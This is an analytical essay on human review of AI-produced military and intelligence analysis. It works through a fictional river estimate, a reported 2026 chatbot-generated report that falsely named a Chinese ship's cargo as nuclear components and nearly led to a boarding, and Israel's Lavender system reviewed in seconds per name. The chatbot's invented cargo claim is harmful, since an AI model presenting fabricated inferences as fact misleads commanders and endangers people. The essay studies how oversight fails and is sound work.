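# Verifying the easy claims and trusting the hard ones in reviews of AI analysis

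## What a reviewer of an AI-drafted estimate can and cannot check

An estimate is a document that combines facts, calculations and judgments to describe a situation and how it may develop. Military headquarters and intelligence agencies write estimates to help a commander or an official decide, for example, whether to move a reserve or warn an ally. Language models can now produce a first draft, which a person then reviews. The reviewer can confirm a place name in a minute, but may be unable to confirm what an enemy commander intends until the enemy acts. The danger is that a reviewer who has confirmed a page of names, dates and sums will also trust the judgment about intent, which those checks did not test.

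### Who writes estimates and who reviews them

US Army staffs maintain running estimates, which they update throughout an operation. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which draws on the Army's 2022 planning manual, an estimate should cover facts, assumptions, the status of friendly units down to two echelons below, enemy activities and capabilities, and civil considerations. Staffs often write under pressure. Hammons's guide for planners, *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, describes a hypothetical group with three days to produce a commander's estimate for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The group misses its briefing slot on the first day because its members cannot agree on which facts matter and which assumptions they need.

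Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the commander takes part in the analysis and validates the results, usually at a staff briefing. The commander then owns, among other things, the account of the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. US intelligence has more layers of review. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires each agency head to run a program of product evaluation, and ODNI runs another across all the agencies. Evaluators work from a list that includes nine tradecraft standards. They can check several of these from the text alone, such as whether the analyst described the sources, labelled the assumptions and used the approved vocabulary for likelihood. Accuracy is also on the list, but they can't check it from the text alone.

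The US military has adopted language models quickly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). A few weeks earlier, officials were speaking proudly of using it for reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base that was assigned to build courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses. One AI-assisted intelligence report, about a Chinese ship's cargo, was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

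None of this shows how many estimates a model drafts. Canter, who has served on staffs in the Pentagon, the White House and the intelligence community, finds in *Automating the Action Officer* (2026) that the typical Pentagon staff officer does much the same work as in 1956. Canter wants agencies to automate a good deal of it, but warns that too much automation would weaken critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. The work consists of papers, courses of action and decision briefs, which closely resemble estimates.

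### An estimate with 40 claims

A fictional division holds the west bank of a river. An enemy brigade with a few thousand soldiers and 90 tanks is on the east bank. The division's commander has one reserve force and must decide tonight whether to send it to the river or to another threatened sector. A staff officer asks a language model to estimate whether the brigade will cross within 72 hours. The draft contains 40 claims and concludes that a crossing is unlikely.

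Of those claims, 32 give locations, unit names, bridge load limits and sums. For example:

- The brigade's headquarters is in a rail town 14 kilometres east of the river.
- The northern road bridge bears loads of up to 60 tonnes.
- At one tank every two minutes, the brigade's 90 tanks need three hours to cross.

The remaining eight concern intent, readiness, timing and likely reaction, and include these:

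- The enemy commander means to hold the east bank and is massing forces there only to pin the division down.
- Two of the brigade's three battalions are not ready for a night crossing.
- If the division moves its reserve to the river, the enemy will answer with artillery and stay where it is.

The 32 easy claims are statements that a reviewer can confirm or refute with little effort against a record, a map, a source or a calculation. The eight hard claims are inferences or forecasts that no available record settles and that take expertise, time or later events to test. Easy and hard claims differ in how much time, access and skill a person needs to find out whether they are right.

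### Facts and assumptions in doctrine

US joint doctrine draws a similar, though not identical, distinction between facts and assumptions. The 2017 edition, which Hammons quotes, defines a fact as "a statement of information known to be true". An assumption is a supposition about the present situation or future events that planners presume to be true because they lack facts. Hammons advises planners to write facts in the present tense and assumptions in the future tense. One example of a fact is that a certain adversary's military doctrine has a concept for using weapons of mass destruction early in a conflict, which anyone who has the doctrine can look up. One example of an assumption is that an adversary will use chemical or biological weapons to close key ports. Hammons notes that an assumption can be based on a fact, and here the fact makes the assumption more plausible without establishing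 it.

NATO requires a planning assumption to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Planners may not use one to wish away a critical problem, for instance by crediting their own side with unrealistic successes. A reviewer can check all of this at a desk. An assumption that passes is fit to plan with but may still be false, so NATO treats every assumption as a possible source of risk and calls for an alternative plan if one proves false. *3-21 Assumptions*, a Marine Corps University lesson for planners, tells staffs to record their assumptions and, where possible, send them to higher headquarters, so that the commander there understands the risk a subordinate is accepting. The assumptions appear in operation plans but not in operation orders, because in execution they have become risks. As a result, someone who reads only the order can't see which parts of the reasoning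 were suppositions.

The doctrinal distinction between facts and assumptions differs from the distinction between easy and hard claims in two ways. First, "known to be true" describes what the staff knows, whereas a claim's difficulty depends on how much work a reviewer would need to do to check it. The assumption that a bridge is still standing may take one drone flight to check, while a supposed fact about the number of tanks under a forest canopy may take a week. Second, an inference can be worded like a fact. "Two of the brigade's three battalions are not ready" is in the present tense, so it looks like a fact by Hammons's rule of thumb, but it is an inference, perhaps from fuel deliveries or radio traffic.

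ODNI's directive requires analytic products to clearly distinguish underlying information and assumptions from judgments, which are conclusions that analysts base on information, analysis and assumptions. These labels are only as reliable as the drafter. A language model can write an unhedged sentence about readiness, which is a judgment, as fluently as one about a location, so the reviewer of an AI draft has to check how it labels its claims as well as the claims themselves.

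### What each kind of claim takes to check

Most claims in an estimate are one of the five kinds in the table. The first three are usually easy to check, and the last two are usually hard.

| Kind of claim | Example from the river estimate | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Record fact | The northern bridge bears 60 tonnes | Access to the engineers' register and a few minutes |
| Citation | A named patrol report puts the headquarters in the rail town | Finding the report and reading the relevant passage |
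| Calculation | 90 tanks need three hours to cross | Redoing the sum and confirming its inputs |
| Inference | Two battalions are not ready | Expertise, the underlying evidence and a search for other explanations |
| Forecast | The brigade is unlikely to cross within 72 hours | Waiting, and a record of many similar forecasts |

Even the easy rows have limits. A reviewer can confirm that the draft matches the register, but the register may be ten years old. A citation needs two checks, one that the report exists and one that it supports the sentence attached to it, and the second can involve interpretation. The calculation is the most misleading of the three. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that ninety tanks at two-minute intervals take 180 minutes, but the calculation assumes that tanks can keep to those intervals at night and under fire, which is hard to judge.

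Forecasts are hard to check because one outcome is weak evidence for or against them. In ODNI's vocabulary, "unlikely" means a probability of 20 to 45 percent. If the analyst means 30 percent and the brigade crosses on the second day, that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because events with a 30 percent probability happen about three times in ten. Testing it properly takes a run of comparable forecasts, and the commander must decide tonight. ODNI does ask analysts to name indicators, developments that would change the judgment if someone detected them, and these at least give a reviewer something to look for before the 72 hours are up.

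A claim's importance to the decision doesn't depend on how easy it is to check. The name of the brigade's supply company is easy to check but makes no difference to where the reserve goes. The bridge's load limit is just as easy to check, and it could decide where the reserve goes, because if the true figure is 30 tonnes, a 45-tonne tank cannot use the bridge. The enemy commander's intent is hard to check and matters a great deal. A prediction of how the enemy's press releases would describe a crossing would be equally hard to check but of little use tonight.

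The claims a commander most wants tend to be hard ones, since a commander who could look up the answer would not need an estimate. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to lower the risk of being wrong, so a good estimate cannot leave out its hard claims. The forms that staffs fill in may discourage such judgments. According to a critique in Small Wars Journal (2025), weak conclusions are partly due to the common format for running estimates, a four-box chart for facts, assumptions, constraints and the like that gives little emphasis to conclusions and recommendations.

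### How a clean check misleads

If the reviewer of the river estimate has three hours and an easy claim takes five minutes to check on average, the 32 easy claims take two hours and forty minutes. That leaves twenty minutes for the eight hard claims, or two and a half minutes each, which is about long enough to reread them. The result is a partial check, a review that tests only some of a document's claims.

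So far nobody has clearly made a mistake. Time is short, and wrong load limits are worth catching. The reviewer could pass the draft on with an accurate note, "32 claims confirmed, eight judgments not tested". The commander would then know that the judgments had not been tested, though one might object that the three hours were badly spent.

The harm comes from carry-over, in which the reviewer extends confidence gained from checked claims to unchecked ones. Suppose the reviewer gives the conclusion a 60 percent chance of being sound before the check. All 32 easy claims turn out to be right, so the reviewer raises the chance to 85 percent and reports that the estimate checks out. Those 25 points are carry-over, because the check produced no new evidence about the enemy's intent or readiness. This is easy to miss because 32 of the 40 claims were verified, and "80 percent verified" sounds like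 a description of the whole document, even though none of the eight judgments was verified.

A reviewer who verifies the easy claims and trusts the hard ones leaves a full review log in which every entry is true. If nobody had reviewed the draft, the log would be empty, and a supervisor who asked for it would notice. More care would help a reviewer who overlooked a wrong grid reference, but the reviewer of the river estimate could check the same 32 claims again and get the same correct result.

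A third related problem is deference to the machine. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may lead operators to defer too much. That kind of trust can arise before anyone has checked anything, whereas carry-over follows real checking, so the reviewer may find it harder to doubt.

Confirming an easy claim can still justify some added confidence in a hard claim that rests on it. NATO has planners reason from factor to deduction to conclusion. In its example, a seaport has limited capacity (factor), so it cannot take large heavy forces quickly (deduction), so the alliance should send units ahead to enlarge it (conclusion). A reviewer who confirms the port's capacity has ruled out one way the deduction could be wrong, but others remain.

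The claim about the enemy commander's intent has no such support. The brigade could have the same headquarters, the same 90 tanks and the same bridge in front of it whether it plans to cross tonight or stay where it is. Confirming those details therefore doesn't change how likely either plan is.

A reviewer might still learn something about the drafter from the details. A staff officer who is careless with unit names may also be careless in reasoning, and a reviewer who has worked with that officer for years may have good grounds for judging one by the other. The grounds are less clear with a language model, because looking up a load limit and inferring a commander's intent are different tasks, and Kane and Chaudhry point out that the reliability of frontier models varies enormously from task to task.

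Whether a clean check of 32 claims justifies more confidence in the other eight depends largely on whether errors in the two groups have common causes. A reviewer who has only one draft and 32 confirmed claims has very little evidence about that.

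## The 2026 intelligence report that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had identified the ship's cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and the error came from a chatbot that an analyst had consulted about the cargo. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September, and nearly everything public about the episode comes from their sources. As in the river estimate, the decision depended on an inference that was probably much harder to check than the details around it.

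### From the manifest to the aircraft

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board, into a chatbot. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. This may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official said the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

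The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, which agencies gather by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report.

Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the vessel, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Four people told CNN about the plan. According to the passage of CNN's story reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations, said military planes were already in the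 air.

Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation. They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on the ship. They called off the operation before anyone boarded, and the ship continued its commercial voyage. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

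### The one claim that mattered

Nobody has published the report, so any list of its claims is partly guesswork. It presumably named the ship, gave its position and referred to its manifest. The table lists those claims alongside the one about the cargo.

| Probable claim | How a reader could have checked it | What a confirmation would show about the cargo |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's name and flag | Look it up in a ship register | Nothing |
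| Its position | Compare transponder data, or send an aircraft to look | Nothing |
| A manifest exists | Ask the headquarters in Hawaii for it | Nothing, until someone reads it |
| The goods are parts for a nuclear weapons programme | Go through the manifest and the intercepts with a specialist, or open the containers | Whether the report was right |

A reader could have confirmed the ship's name, position and manifest and been no closer to knowing whether it carried anything dangerous, because a ship with harmless cargo, such as washing machines, would also have all three.

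How hard the cargo claim was to check depends on what the manifest listed, which is not public. If it listed tractor parts and the chatbot made up the rest, the claim was easy to check and nobody did, since anyone with the manifest could have refuted the report in minutes. If it listed vacuum pumps, which are useful in both dairies and uranium enrichment plants, a reader would have needed an expert in how weapons programmes buy equipment, and even the expert might have been unsure. The officials who stopped the operation reached their view in the time left before the boarding, which is weak evidence that the manifest listed tractor parts.

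It is only weak evidence because they did not need to find out what was on the ship. Finding that the report gave no good reason to believe there were nuclear components on board was enough to call off the boarding. Confirming the claim would have been far more difficult. The surest way was to open the containers, but US forces would have had to board the ship to do that, and the intelligence was meant to justify that boarding. So the easy and useful check was to examine the basis for the conclusion.

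The mixture of sources would have made even that check awkward, because a reader with the manifest but no access to the intercepts could not have retraced the chatbot's reasoning. Confirming that each source was genuine would not have been enough either. Suppose the manifest names a buyer, and an intercept connects a company of the same name to a weapons programme. A reviewer could look up both records and find that the report quotes them correctly, but the conclusion would still be false if they were two different companies. Nothing public indicates that this happened, but it is a common way for an inference to fail even when every citation is accurate.

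### What readers infer from a standard format

The people who received the report had not seen the analyst's exchange with the chatbot. They saw a document that The Maritime Executive described as "formatted like any other". Ynet says military decision-makers are used to treating this format as reliable. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

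Trusting a format can be reasonable. When people write reports by hand, a finding in the standard layout has usually taken someone time, and often a colleague or supervisor has read it. Readers can't observe that work, but they learn from experience that reports in that layout tend to be reliable. The layout is evidence of the work as long as the two usually occur together.

AI can make a report's standard format a less reliable sign that its finding is sound. In an invented example, a command's analysts produce 100 findings a month, of which 80 are sound. Writing up a finding takes an afternoon and a supervisor's attention, which weeds out most of the unsound ones. Of the 80 findings that become standard reports, 76 are sound, or 95 percent. Then the command gets a tool that formats all 100 findings in minutes, and nobody adds another review. Now only 80 percent of the reports are sound.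 The analysts are no worse and the reports look the same, but a reader who relies on the old rate will trust 20 unsound reports a month instead of four.

Reformatting can also remove information. A chatbot's window shows the analyst's question, the material the analyst supplied and any doubts in the answer, but a finished report may leave all of this out. It is not known whether the ship report mentioned AI, but officials discovered AI's role only when they examined the document closely, so any mention can't have been prominent. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable. In practice, according to CNN, organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI generates.

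A line at the top of the report disclosing that the analyst used AI would probably have helped in this case. Such disclosures may help less as AI use spreads through the military, because readers will stop noticing a label that appears on nearly everything. Readers also couldn't tell from "AI-assisted" whether the chatbot had corrected a comma or invented the cargo. A more useful note would identify the sentence that came from the chatbot and state whether anyone had compared it with the manifest.

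It is uncertain how much the format contributed to the near miss. None of the coverage quotes a commander who trusted the report because of how it looked. There was a war on, the report came from a special operations command, and the consequences of letting real nuclear components through would have been enormous. Any of these could have set the aircraft moving even if the analyst had sent the same finding in a two-line email.

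### What is still unknown

Many outlets have carried the story, but the articles by Ynet, Schuler and The Maritime Executive all relay CNN's reporting, so their agreement adds very little. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also gave no immediate comment, according to an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and did not specify where it was going. The claim that the intelligence report was false therefore rests on CNN's anonymous sources, although the decision to call off the boarding fits their account.

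The source presumably used "entirely false" to mean that the conclusion was baseless, since there was a Chinese ship and it did have a manifest. Once the claim about the cargo had proved wrong, it made no difference to readers how many of the other details were right.

The closest thing to an official response in the September coverage is a letter from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the incident. They also asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. The letter doesn't corroborate CNN's account, because it relies on public reports and refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination. It also attributes the circulated intelligence to Special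 Operations Command Pacific, whereas Ynet reports that this command supplied the information the analyst entered into the chatbot. It is unclear whether any inspector general has opened an inquiry.

The senators want tradecraft standards strong enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". A reviewer could come close to meeting that goal for ship names and citations but cannot meet it for inferences, because nobody can certify in advance that every judgment in a report is correct. A reviewer can at least check whether a judgment has support, for instance by giving the manifest to a second analyst who has not seen the first analyst's answer.

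The most serious gap in the evidence on carry-over is that nobody has described what anyone checked before the late review. Perhaps a watch officer confirmed the ship's name and position and so grew more confident about the cargo, which would be carry-over of the kind seen in the river estimate. Or perhaps nobody checked anything and the staff trusted the command that sent the report. The published facts show that an apparently untested inference reached commanders and set forces in motion, but not whether successful checks of easier claims were the reason. Reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets, is more specific about what the human reviewers looked at.

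A more charitable reading is that the commanders never fully trusted the report. A ship keeps moving while staff deliberate, so it can make sense to launch aircraft first and keep checking the intelligence until the moment of boarding. On this view the review worked, and The Maritime Executive calls the outcome merely a misuse of resources. The timing makes this less reassuring. The coverage doesn't explain what prompted officials to look again, or whether any procedure required them to. If a routine step caught the error, it should catch the next one, but if the error came to light only because one officer happened to be uneasy, the next one may be missed. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, but gave no number that would show how often reviews catch them.

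An inspector general could settle much of this by asking who opened the manifest and when, whether anyone looked up the ship before the planes took off, and what they concluded from finding it where the report had placed it. The answers would show whether the staff had checked the wrong things or had checked nothing. A staff that checked nothing needs a rule requiring someone to check, but such a rule would change little if the staff had already confirmed the ship's name and position, because the reviewers would have complied with it.

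The text of the AFP story attributes the mistake to the chatbot, while the summary that The Straits Times attached to it attributes the mistake to the analyst. Both are defensible, because the chatbot produced a false statement and the analyst put it in a report that other people would act on. The Maritime Executive points out that companies that adopt AI hold the person who delivers the work accountable for it. That is a sensible rule for the analyst, but it doesn't settle what the recipients should have done with a report whose origin they could not see.

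### The school at Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, also in 2026, seems to have involved a claim that was much easier to check. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data there, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified one of the targets as a school. A reviewer who read the note could have checked records to settle whether the building was a school, without having to judge anyone's intentions. Some of the criticism has therefore fallen on people rather than the software. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's work on military AI, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated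 on counterterrorism, and that the jobs were already hard to fill in 2017. More staff and more diligent checking of simple facts might well have saved the school. With the Chinese ship, the same diligence could have confirmed the ship's name and position but missed the error about its cargo, and a boarding party could still have been sent.

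## Lavender and the check that a target was male

Lavender is a computer system that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to help find members of armed groups. Abraham (2024) described it in *‘Lavender’*, an April article for +972 Magazine and Local Call. The article relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. The Israeli military rejects this account.

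Lavender is a classifier, a program that sorts cases by their resemblance to known examples. It is not a language model and doesn't draft estimates. Its developers supplied data on known operatives, and the program looked for other people with the same characteristics. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, doesn't name Lavender but gives examples of characteristics such a program might use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

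A reviewer of one of Lavender's names still faces the same problem as the reviewer of the river estimate. Lavender infers from phone records, contacts and similar data that a man belongs to Hamas's military wing. Testing that inference takes expertise and access to the raw intelligence, while confirming that the target is male takes a few seconds. If anything, the reviewer of a score is worse off, because a drafted estimate usually gives some reasons that a reader can question.

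### Twenty seconds per name

*‘Lavender’* (2024), in the AI Incident Database's copy, reports that in earlier wars an officer who wanted approval to kill someone at home had to gather evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then establish where they lived and when they were there. Israeli intelligence could do this for a few dozen commanders. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target, whatever their rank. According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

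If a proper review took an hour per name, 20 analysts working eight-hour days would need 231 days to review 37,000 names. At 20 seconds per name, one analyst could finish in 26 days. The one-hour figure is a guess, but any realistic figure would make the short check tempting to an army that wanted targets immediately.

B., a senior officer, said that staff checked more at first, but later confirmed only that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. The reasoning was that the military wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Officers did not have to find out why Lavender had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. B. did dozens of these checks a day and said he had "zero added value as a human".

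A woman's voice was therefore strong evidence of an error, which made the check worth its 20 seconds, but a man's voice was very weak evidence that Lavender was right, because about half the population would pass. Suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents belonged to the military wings and that all of them were men. A resident picked at random would have a 1.3 percent chance of being a member, and learning that the resident was male would raise the chance to 2.6 percent.

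The check is even weaker for people already on the list. By the officers' figures, the list had 37,000 names and a 10 percent error rate, so 3,700 names were wrong. If nine in ten of the people marked by mistake are men, the check removes 370 women and leaves 3,330 wrongly marked men. For any man who passes, the chance that Lavender was right rises from 90 percent to just under 91 percent.

The share of men among the people Lavender misidentified is unknown, but B.'s account suggests it was high. He said most of its mistakes came from phones that had changed hands, for example when a Hamas member gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". An officer who listened to that phone would hear a male voice and approve the target. The sources said there was no procedure to catch such errors.

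The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026), a sceptical article about a later film by Abraham, points out that, according to Abraham's own sources, bombing was also subject to an examination of collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians. This is a fair correction to accounts in which a 20-second check of the target's sex was the only step between a score and a bomb. However, the examination did not test whether the target had been correctly identified, so an officer could count the people in a house accurately and still have the wrong man.

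It is less clear that the reported check produced carry-over in the officers who performed it. B. doesn't seem to have believed that a male voice confirmed membership of Hamas. He trusted the list because he thought Lavender had "proven itself", and he saw his own role as a formality. People later in the process may have been more prone to carry-over, because they could learn that an officer had approved a target without learning what the officer had checked. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when people approve targets in seconds, their signatures reveal very little about who is being killed. An NZ Herald article adds that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the military had derived the information. Readers of the report on the Chinese ship had a similar difficulty.

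### The sample behind the 90 percent figure

B.'s trust in the system had some basis. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of "several hundred" names Lavender had selected. They found that it had identified people's affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved sweeping use of the system. Nobody has published the exact size of the sample. Ynetnews repeats the 90 percent figure from the Guardian, but this isn't independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

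This was a much better test than listening for a male voice. The staff checked the hard claim itself, and they chose names at random instead of picking those easiest to look up. If "several hundred" means 400, and the manual checkers were always right, the error rate for the list they sampled was probably between 7 and 13 percent. On a list of 37,000 names, that would be roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people.

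The manual checkers may sometimes have been wrong. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the checkers may have had little information about the people who made up most of the list. It is also unclear whether they knew that Lavender had marked everyone in the sample. If they did, that could have inclined them to agree with it.

Even a perfect sample would give only an average. If 27,000 of the 37,000 names had high scores and were right 97 percent of the time, while the other 10,000 barely reached the threshold and were right 71 percent of the time, the list as a whole would be 90 percent accurate. But an officer with a name from the second group would face a 29 percent chance of error, which the overall figure would not show. The chance of error would be even higher if the officer learned that the man's phone had recently belonged to someone else.

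The average also stops applying when the list changes. B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known operatives less closely, so the added names are probably wrong more often than the original ones. The reported peak of 37,000 depended on where the army set the threshold, and there is no public account of whether the sample came from a list with the same threshold.

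According to B., the army also defined "operative" more broadly at times, and Lavender then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the data science team, said the team had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. He thought this made the system more likely to mark civilians by mistake. A broad definition could also have distorted the accuracy check. If the checkers counted a civil defence worker as affiliated with Hamas, they would have recorded the name as correct, although a stricter checker would have called it an error.

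The table applies these possibilities to the reported 37,000 names. Its last two rows use invented assumptions to show how much the total could vary and still be consistent with the sample.

| Assumption | People on the list who are not in a military wing |
|---|---|
| The sample's 10 percent error rate holds for the whole list | 3,700 |
| The true rate is between 7 and 13 percent, the likely range for a sample of 400 | 2,600 to 4,800 |
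| The sample described 20,000 names, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 that were wrong 40 percent of the time | 8,800 |
| The 10 percent rate holds, but one in ten of the names counted as correct belongs to a police officer or civil defence worker | About 7,000 |

None of these figures estimates deaths. The 37,000 were potential targets, and the sources disagree about how many the army pursued. One said everyone Lavender marked eventually went into the systems that tracked targets to their homes. E., another officer, said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. If E. is right, much of that bombing happened before the army had the 90 percent figure.

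Some of the officers defended relying on the average. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in war there is no time to examine every junior militant, so an army has to accept a margin of error. It is reasonable to ask how Lavender compares with manual review, which also produces errors, perhaps more under that kind of strain. But nobody has published an error rate for the older manual process to compare with the 10 percent. A commander who accepts the margin still doesn't know which names are wrong. The sources said the army attacked these people at home, usually at night with their families present, and two said it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

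### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded in April 2024 with a statement that the Guardian published. The AI Incident Database reproduces it as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process".

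According to the statement, Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of terrorist organisations, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. Analysts must independently examine each identified target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the further restrictions in IDF directives. IDF procedures also require an assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target. The IDF said it does not strike when the expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

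In the rest of the statement, which concerns the wider conduct of the war, the IDF accused Hamas of placing fighters and military assets among civilians and using the population as a human shield. The IDF said that it directs strikes only at military targets, investigates exceptional incidents, chooses munitions with nearby civilians in mind and uses precision-guided ones in the clear majority of strikes. It rejected "outright" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

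The IDF says its directives require an independent examination of each target, while the officers say the army told them they did not need one. Analysts working under pressure could have departed from the written directives, and the IDF's statement doesn't describe what they did in October 2023. If they did examine every name independently, the 90 percent figure matters much less, because nobody would have been relying on an average.

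The denial that any system makes predictions is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Abraham quotes a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which an officer identified as Colonel Yoav described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The military used that tool in 2021, but Abraham's sources say the military developed Lavender for the current war, so the two may be different systems. The NZ Herald article, however, describes Lavender itself as a machine-learning tool that predicts membership with a percentage score.

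### What has emerged since 2024

Outsiders have learned more about the dispute than about the system. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the evidence pointed to more concern with speed than accuracy, but that nobody could fully assess the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law. Legal analysis alone cannot settle which account of the 20 seconds is true.

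The largest addition is testimony from 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor (2026) interviewed them over three years for a documentary, which they introduce in *‘NAZA’*, the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The 24 cannot all be counted as new witnesses alongside the original six, because Abraham also wrote the 2024 report and the filmmakers had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations.

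The day after the September premiere, the IDF responded that nobody could verify the interviewees' identities or whether they had served at all, and that only human personnel select and approve strikes. It gave a longer reply on 1 October. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, lists the reply's seven points. One names Lavender and describes it as a database that assists intelligence analysts, not a list of targets approved for attack. Both sides therefore agree that a database called Lavender exists, but they disagree about what it produces and how officers used it.

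The IDF also argued that the interviewees had seen only the early intelligence stages of a longer process. If so, an officer could truthfully describe a 20-second check without knowing that a colleague later examined the same target properly. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports the further complaint that the film gives no dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes, which would make them impossible to verify. The IDF had not obtained a copy of the film and relied partly on a representative who attended a screening.

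The Guardian, which released the film online on 7 December, disputes the IDF's description of the witnesses. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026), the newspaper says some of them took part in the final approval of strikes. It also says it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources.

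The military has not said how often officers overrode recommendations from AI tools. That number would be a good test of the two accounts. If Lavender was wrong about one name in ten and analysts examined each name independently, they should have rejected about 3,700 of 37,000. If they rejected only a few hundred, nearly all of them women, that would fit B.'s description. A high rejection rate wouldn't prove that analysts had removed the right people, but it would strongly suggest that they did more than listen for a man's voice.

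## How auditors check complex accounting estimates piece by piece

Company auditors also review estimates that other people have drafted, and researchers have asked them in detail how they do it. Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates. A fair value is the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale on the date of the accounts. An impairment is a cut a company makes to an asset's recorded value when the asset is no longer worth that much. If nobody is trading the asset, the company has to work out these figures from its records, a formula and assumptions about the future, much the same ingredients as in a military estimate.

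ISA 540 (Revised), the international auditing standard on estimates, separates data from assumptions, much as military doctrine separates facts from assumptions. Its text appears in the Philippine version, AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*. Data is information that someone can observe directly or obtain from a party outside the company. Assumptions are judgments, such as those about a discount rate or future conditions. Data can still include claims that are hard to check, because the standard counts an economic forecast from an outside source as data.

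### An impairment test that depends on growth

Suppose a company owns a bottling business with a recorded value of $110 million. The business produced $8 million in cash last year. Management assumes that this cash will grow by 3 percent a year indefinitely, and it discounts future cash at 10 percent a year, so that $1.10 due in a year counts as $1 today. A standard formula divides next year's cash by the discount rate minus the growth rate:

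Value = $8.24 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.03) = $117.7 million

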